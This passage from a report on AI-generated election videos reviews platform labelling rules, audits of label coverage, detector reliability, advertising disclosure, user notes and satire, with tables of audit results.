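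People need the right detector to find a watermark. In August 2026, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, found detectors for only six of 13 companies and fooled all but one of the detectors. Chatbots are a poor substitute for a detector. Most of those the Brennan Center tested misjudged fake images, including some they had generated themselves. Ahmed reports that they still failed after a California law began requiring AI companies to add provenance data and offer free detection tools.

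A missing mark therefore doesn't show whether a file is real footage or AI-generated. An AI-generated file may come from a tool that adds no mark, have lost its metadata on a platform, or contain a watermark that the checker can't read. Finding a mark is much more informative. In the Oregon complaint about the picture of Julia Brim-Edwards, the metadata contradicted the claim that the designer had used Photoshop and not AI. Metadata that didn't mention AI wouldn't have shown that the claim was true.

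### What creators have to label

The table shows the platforms' rules in August 2026, as Rijsbosch and colleagues found them.

| Platform | What creators must label | What triggers an automatic label | Where the label appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Photorealistic content that AI generated or meaningfully altered | YouTube's AI tools, C2PA metadata or an internal detection system | Sometimes on the video, sometimes only in the description |
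| Instagram (Meta) | Photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio, but not images | Meta's AI tools or industry-standard signals | Sometimes on the post, sometimes only in the description |
| TikTok | Realistic scenes or people that are AI-generated or heavily edited | TikTok's AI effects or C2PA metadata | On the post |
| X | Nothing, although X prohibits some kinds of manipulated media | X doesn't say | On the post |

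The three platforms that require labels base the requirement on how realistic a video looks, so a creator can't avoid it by calling a lifelike video satire. Ken Paxton's video of James Talarico rewriting Genesis would need a label on all three. Obvious cartoons get lighter treatment. YouTube puts the notice for unrealistic or animated content only in the expanded description, according to Music Business Worldwide's *YouTube will now automatically detect and label AI videos*. That seems sensible for videos that draw politicians as toddlers, since nobody will mistake them for real footage.

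Automatic AI labels can be wrong. YouTube lets creators correct them, unless the video was made with YouTube's own AI tools or has C2PA metadata showing that AI generated all of it. Such corrections were rare elsewhere when *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) examined platforms' policies. It found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that offered appeals for human-made work labelled as AI. A campaign needs a fast appeal if its genuine footage gets an AI label a few days before the vote.

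### How many AI-made videos get a label?

In its first audit, in October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on five platforms. The platforms labeled only 169 of them (33%). Google and Meta regularly failed to label material from their own AI tools.

Later tests found improvement. Indicator repeated its audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. In September, Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded 17 files from ten tools and checked for labels after 24 hours. They uploaded only the eight videos to YouTube.

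| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 | Labelled in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | About 50% | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |

Instagram's gain is too large to be due to chance, but some of it may come from the different mix of tools. The results for individual tools are less reliable. In March, YouTube correctly labelled everything from OpenAI's models, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. In September, it missed the only OpenAI video in the test.

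The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads in September, or 61%. This was an easy test, because the files came straight from the tools and 15 of the 17 had detectable provenance data. Someone trying to deceive voters would probably remove that data before uploading.

In late August, Rijsbosch and colleagues also searched the four platforms for other people's posts, using words such as "war", "flood" and "trump". Three of the researchers examined 400 of the resulting posts by eye. They identified 43 deepfakes, only 14 of which had a platform label. They used the European Commission's definition of a deepfake, which covers invented people and events as well as real politicians.

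Because the audit found so few deepfakes, the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 47%. The researchers counted only posts with clear signs of AI or other manipulation, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts that they couldn't identify as AI-generated had an AI label, so platforms caught some material that the researchers missed. The audit came before the EU's December deadline for older AI systems to mark their output, so platforms may now have more marks to detect.

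Platforms now do more of the labelling themselves. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), a study by the research group AI Forensics, found that creators had added all but one of the labels on TikTok videos. In the 2026 audit, creators had added only 37% of TikTok's labels. Viewers can still miss a label, since 40% of Instagram's appeared only in the post's description.

### Advertisements

A platform has more control over an advertisement than over an ordinary post, because the advertiser is a paying customer and the platform can check the video before showing it. Meta requires advertisers to disclose photorealistic video in political advertisements if it was made with another company's AI tools and shows a real person doing something they didn't do. Meta added automated detection for these advertisements in June 2026, according to Everything-PR, a public relations site. Google also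 requires disclosure in election advertisements.

Meta's wording seems to cover staged quotations. The National Republican Senatorial Committee would therefore have to disclose its use of AI if it ran a Facebook advertisement showing its video of Talarico reading his old posts, even though most of the words were his.

TikTok banned paid political advertising in 2019, while X lifted its ban in 2023. TikTok allows AI-generated content in other advertisements only if it is disclosed, according to *Platform AI labeling in 2026* (2026) by Billo, a company that makes video advertisements.

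A rule for advertisements depends partly on advertisers answering honestly and, like many disclosure laws, doesn't cover unpaid posts. A label that Meta adds on Facebook also doesn't appear when the video is shown on television.

### Complaints and user notes

In May 2026, YouTube began letting any adult request the removal of a deepfake of their face, an option politicians and other public figures already had. The system didn't yet cover cloned voices, according to The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos* (2026), so it would have done little about the parody that cloned Kamala Harris's voice.

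Meta relies mainly on labels. Since July 2024, it has removed AI-generated or AI-altered videos only if they break another rule, according to EU DisinfoLab (2023), a research group that has kept updating its overview of platform policies. Meta did take down the false report that Catherine Connolly had withdrawn from the Irish presidential election. But few deepfakes seem to disappear. When Rijsbosch and colleagues checked the 75 deepfakes in their full sample two to four weeks later, four were gone.

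In 2025, Meta also replaced the professional fact-checkers it used to respond to false videos in the United States with notes written by users, as X had done earlier. Users propose notes on posts, and other users rate them. A note appears only if enough people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. This makes it harder for one party's supporters to attach notes to everything they dislike. But agreement takes time, and partisans may never agree on what is misleading about a joke.

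Notes can tell viewers something that the maker left out. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite an analysis of X posts with notes, in which 11% of the notes mentioned AI, compared with 1% of the posts' own captions. But many false posts get no note. In September 2026, Indicator reported that user notes on Instagram covered only 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked, so few people who saw those posts would have found a correction underneath. Professional fact-checkers missed many posts too, so this figure doesn't measure how much protection American users lost.

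### Profit and satire

Critics say platforms have little reason to restrain political videos that hold people's attention. Thessalia Merivaki, who studies how election information spreads, told CNS Maryland (2026) that platforms favour low-quality content that stirs strong emotions because it increases engagement. Some platforms also share revenue with creators, as X did with Charles Curran. YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* says that disclosing AI use won't limit a video's audience or its eligibility to earn money.

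Neglect may explain missing AI labels better than profit does, if labels barely reduce views. AI Forensics found no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI videos on TikTok, though some other studies have found that labels reduce engagement. Hany Farid told Indicator that AI disclosure "is not the highest priority for platforms".

The opposite worry is that companies will decide which political jokes people may see. Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, wrote that "AI lab employees should not be the arbiters" of what people may create. The First Amendment doesn't stop a private company from removing a lawful parody, and a satirist without access to YouTube or Instagram loses much of their audience.

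Satire is also hard to judge from a single post. Before the 2026 midterms, a Facebook page in the "comedian" category published a false story that Pennsylvania officials had ordered election workers to destroy Trump ballots. The story then spread to other platforms without the "comedian" label, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Angie Holan, director of the International Fact-Checking Network, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that "lots of people mistake parody for actual content", and that makers of fake advertisements are too often happy when viewers take the ads literally.

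The worry about judging satire is a good reason to leave most lifelike parodies online. It doesn't excuse failing to label them, because a platform can disclose how a video was made without deciding whether the joke is fair. Google and Meta had even less excuse for missing content made with their own tools.

A platform could leave an unlabelled deepfake of a politician online but refuse to pay its creator until they add a label. A satirist would keep their audience, and the platform would no longer reward people for hiding the use of AI. This would only affect creators who want the money, so it would do little about party committees or foreign governments.
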